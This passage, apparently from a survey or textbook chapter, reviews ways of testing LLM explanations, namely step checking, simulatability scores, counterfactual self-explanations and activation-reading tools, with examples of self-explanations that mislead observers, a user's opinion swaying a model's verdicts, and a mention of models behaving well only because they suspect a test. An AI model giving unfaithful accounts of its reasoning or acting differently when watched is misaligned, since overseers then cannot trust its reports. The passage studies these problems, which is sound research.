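*Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) describes a student who correctly answered that a steel block would move faster than a wooden one after a collision, but wrongly explained that the collision with the wooden block did not conserve momentum. A multiple-choice test would probably have given this student full marks. A language model that also graded the evidence and reasoning came within 3 percentage points of human graders on the share of fully correct answers,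 though the model and the human graders may not have passed the same students.

Checking steps is especially important for mathematical proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. Checking only the final answer would have missed the error in the competition solution where Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example and dismissed infinitely many other cases. But a strict checker can reject good work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a language model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate assistants. On one late part of a problem, the two groups' grades matched on 93% of the solutions, while the model's grades matched each group's on only 33%.

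The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also took marks off for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. The assistants were an imperfect standard, since when they disagreed with each other, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

Small error rates add up over a long explanation. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a sound ten-step explanation has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing. Testers therefore need to run a step checker on correct explanations too, including those that use unusual methods.

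Formal proof checkers, such as Lean, remove this uncertainty. A person or model writes the proof in a precise language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. For the ten-year bond, somebody could take the sum that gave 919 dollars, replace the 4% rate with r, and prove that the price falls as r rises because every term in the sum falls. The checker would reject any attempted proof of the opposite.

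Most explanations are in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal language first. A translator who knows the right argument may repair a wrong step without noticing, much as some judge models filled in the missing parts of definitions. The formal statement must also match the question. A flawless proof that the bond's *yield* rises with the market rate would not answer a question about its price.

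### Matching the designs to the four failures

Minimal pairs and paired explanations test how well a grader or reader detects errors. The other designs can also find errors in an individual explanation. None of these designs can detect when a correct argument did not produce the answer, because the text contains no error to find.

| Design | Reversed relation, reversed conclusion | Sound steps, opposite final answer | Right answer, wrong steps | Correct argument that did not produce the answer |
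|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs with a paraphrase control | Yes | If the edit reverses only the final answer | If the edits change only the steps | No |
| Contradictory label | Yes | Yes | If the reference includes the steps | No |
| Separate usefulness and correctness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden conclusion | If testers know the right answer | Yes | Not if the errors cancel | No |
| Explanations for both answers | Yes | If the author writes such cases | If the author writes such cases | No |
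| Step checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

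## Tests that ask an explanation to predict behaviour

Nobody can tell from explanation A that the quiz program picked "falls" only because it came last in the list, but a reader can use A to predict what the program will do next. Anyone who believes A will wrongly expect the program to pick "falls" again when that option is no longer last.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the explained system will do on new inputs. The usual test has four steps:

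1. A system answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, who can be a person or a language model, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the system's answer to the changed version.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The researchers put the changed question to the system and compare both predictions with its actual answer.

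The gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

### Reversed explanations lead to reversed predictions

Suppose that a program normally applies the right rule about bonds, but slips once, answers that the price rises and prints explanation B. The researchers then ask it four more questions:

| Changed question | Prediction from B | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
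| The market rate falls to 2%. What happens to the price? | Falls | Rises |
| The market rate rises to 5%. What happens to the price? | Rises | Falls |
| The rate rises to 4%, but the bond has only five years left. What happens to the price? | Rises | Falls |
| Would an otherwise identical bond with a 5% coupon cost more or less? | Less | More |

An observer who knows nothing about bonds will guess two of the four correctly on average. After reading B, the same observer gets none right, so B's gain is −50 points, even though its topical relevance is 3/3. If the program had answered "falls" and printed A, the observer would have got all four right, a gain of +50 points.

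The changed questions have to involve the step that is wrong. One of the earlier explanations reached the right answer through two errors that cancel out: existing bonds now pay more, and buyers give less for a bond that pays more. Somebody who believes this will predict the first three answers correctly and get only the question about the coupon wrong. The explanation would still show a gain of 25 points on these four questions.

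Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments to isolate how much explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They compared five explanation methods on text and tables, and found much room for improvement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision measures how often such expectations match the model's answers, and generality measures how wide a range of new questions the explanation covers. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. But they measured only predictions made with the explanation, so we can't tell from their scores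 how well people would have predicted the answers without it.

### Normalised gain

A gain of 5 points is more impressive if the observer was already right 90% of the time than if the observer was guessing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

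If observers are right 72% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 0.09/0.28 ≈ 0.32, which means the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. A negative value means the explanations misled the observers.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Most of the changed questions came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and sex, which kept them realistic. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, the average normalised gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

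In one of these dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". An observer who accepts this explanation will predict that it also stays on course when the men and women change places. But in that version it swerved, killing the men. The principle was relevant to the dilemma, but it evidently did not determine the model's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. But each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results.

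Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's behaviour wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The definition does not appear to require that the observers did better without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict. In questions about income, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The explanations therefore seem to have misrepresented how the models weighed relevant facts more than they concealed bias.

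No observer can fully predict a model whose answers to the same question vary between runs. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an estimated normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 4.3 percentage points for the GPT-5 family (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. They take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. That may be so, but the substitutes kept roughly 90% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model that gave the answer.

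### How the choice of questions changes the result

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of changing a question. They started from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Three of the methods each used a different language model to write free variations. The other four added facts, replaced a key term with a related one, changed a quantity word (such as "all" to "some") or reversed an assumption. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Reversing an assumption changed it to whether they could if somebody altered them to the size, shape and weight of pins.

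Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without and then with its explanations. Judge models did the same on a larger set. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions by people and by one judge, GPT-4.1, which read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

| How the question changed | People, without | People, with | Judge, without | Judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts | 76 | 82 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
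| Related term | 76 | 80 | 34.8 | 49.9 |
| Quantity word | 82 | 84 | 32.9 | 56.3 |
| Reversed assumption | 36 | 40 | 53.0 | 71.6 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | 48.8 | 69.3 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | 66.0 | 80.9 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 | 60.2 | 78.2 |

The volunteers' overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A rise in accuracy this small could be due to chance, and there was no improvement on two of the seven kinds of question, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent. Seeing each item a second time may also have made people more confident. Some explanations made predictions worse. One volunteer dropped a correct prediction about police officers because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

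The judge's gains look much larger, but it could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, explanations raised the share of questions on which the judge guessed from 76.8% to 91.9%. Its accuracy when it guessed rose from 86.0% to 88.1%. Guessing more often would by itself have raised its overall accuracy from 66% to about 79% (0.919 × 0.860), which is 13 of the 15 points it gained. The volunteers had to answer every question, so their accuracy could not rise in this way.

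Changed questions that are too easy also hide differences between explanations. When the researchers added facts to the questions, the judge was right 82.2% of the time without an explanation, and reading one raised its accuracy by only 1 point. When they changed a quantity word instead, the same model's explanations raised the judge's accuracy by 23 points. A single simulatability score therefore means little without a description of the questions used.

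Later in 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used questions about Wikipedia passages, and the "changed" question was another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the observer's exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4 points. In the earlier study, the two kinds had helped about equally. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the model gained 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word gained almost nothing. A fluent rewrite of the highlighted evidence gained about 2 points, so fluency evidently did not make the evidence more useful.

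Some of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning may have little to do with understanding the model, since Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. In one published example, the changed question is about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the statement that the passage does not mention such an office. This is close to leakage, where an explanation gives the answer away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tries to avoid leakage by using only extracts from the input as explanations. It trains one copy of a model to imitate the original with these extracts and another without them, then compares the two.

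An explanation can also fail to help because the observer already has the information. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a program's forecast of a household's electricity use and SHAP values. The judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to the three most influential inputs. They were right 53.3% of the time without a prose explanation and 57.9% with one, but the difference was not significant. The prose mostly restated the SHAP values, which already showed the directions. In another task, explanations raised the judges' confidence slightly, and explanations of a different week's forecast raised it about as much.

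### Asking a model how to change its own answer

Researchers can test a model without an observer by asking it to edit the input so that its answer would change. This edit is called a counterfactual self-explanation. For example, a model that has called a film review negative might replace "dull" with "gripping". The researchers then give it the edited review and check whether it answers "positive".

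Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. They measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer. They also measured how small the edits were and what share of them fell on words that people had marked as evidence. The flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size.

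In one condition, the models had to name the key evidence before editing it. Their edits became smaller and fell more often on the words people had marked, which made the explanations look better. But the edits also tended to change the answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful. Overlap with marked words is a form of topical relevance, since it measures whether the model edited the right part of the text but not whether the edit changed the answer as promised.

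A high flip rate shows that an edit was enough to change the answer, but not that the edited words had produced the original answer. A model might call a review negative because of its one-star rating, then change its answer when "dull" becomes "the best film ever made".

### Explaining unusual behaviour in real conversations

Most of these tests use short questions with two possible answers, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts that came mostly from real conversations. In one prompt, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled it, since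 it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with those names but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

The method, called CHIVE, finds such cases automatically:

1. The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
3. It tests possible causes by editing the prompt, typically 10 to 15 times. The target writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
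4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more, as false if it changed it by 15 or less, and drop the rest. False claims are still plausible, because the investigating model selected them for testing. Further filters remove vague causes, effects that do not recur and edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims, about half of them true, so always predicting no change would do no better than chance.

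Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help an observer judge these claims. All observers saw the conversation, and some could also call one tool up to five times. The tools were a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

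| Observer | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. More tool calls, different prompts and a second target model, Qwen3-8B, did not change the conclusion.

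The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma chose xQc because he is famous, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

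The NLA lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims and raised it from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus's signal-detection sensitivity (d′) stayed almost the same (1.26 and 1.21), but it became more reluctant to predict a change.

### What "no improvement" does and does not show

The result is good evidence that these tools add little for a strong observer who has already read the conversation, at least when a visible feature of the prompt caused the behaviour. The observers had room to improve, although nobody knows how much, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The result does not show that activations lack the information the observers were missing. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, because these come close to running the experiment the observer is supposed to predict.

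Developers mostly want such tools for questions they can't settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The companion post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, argues that the tools may be more useful for such questions, but that causal claims based on them should count only as suggestive evidence for now. That caution seems right, because the tools' failures on causes that can be checked are a reason to doubt their other explanations too.

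Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether researchers need NLAs to come up with hypotheses, since defenders might argue that the descriptions are meant for this and not for choosing between hypotheses. They took four causes that Anthropic's researchers had found with an NLA, such as the faulty training data behind the answers in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess each one from a description of the behaviour alone. The right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the result weakens the case that researchers needed an NLA to think of these causes.

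The models' own explanations did no better on this test. Across five observer models, explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve predictions over the conversation alone. After training on the investigators' explanations, both models wrote explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific and often false predictions. Mayne and colleagues had found clear gains, but for choices based on a short list of facts, which are probably easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation.

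Another experiment shows why mentioning the right cause is not enough. Users stated an opinion before asking a model to judge who had behaved badly in a dispute. The opinion changed the model's verdict in half of the chosen cases and made little or no difference in the other half. When Opus 4.8 had to explain the verdicts, it attributed all of them to the user's opinion. Its explanations would all pass a test that checks only whether they mention the opinion, but they did not distinguish the verdicts the opinion changed from the rest.

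### Faithful accounts of wrong answers

Simulatability measures how well an explanation fits a system's behaviour, even if that behaviour is wrong. For instance, a program with the rule that lower pay means a higher price will answer "rises", print explanation B and get all four changed questions wrong. An observer who has read B predicts all four errors, so B gets the highest possible score.

Testers therefore need to pair the test with a measure of correctness. Where they know the right answers, they can use the same predictions for both, by comparing them first with the program's answers and then with the facts:

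| Program | Explanation | Predictions that match the program | Predictions that match the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Backwards rule | B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Backwards rule, but answered "falls" by accident | A | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right rule, but answered "rises" by accident | B | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

An investor who wants to learn about bonds needs a high score in the last column, while someone deciding when to rely on the program needs one in the second-to-last column and then has to check whether the predicted behaviour is good.

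Lukassen and colleagues tested what happens when nobody makes that second check for the reader. They corrupted the past consumption figures behind 60 forecasts and had language models describe accurately how the program had used the corrupted figures. Judge models recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the explanations and only 15% with them. They also accepted 95.0% of the sound forecasts without explanations and 98.3% with them, so d′, which measures how well they told sound forecasts from corrupted ones, hardly changed (1.12 without and 1.08 with). The explanations mainly made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable.
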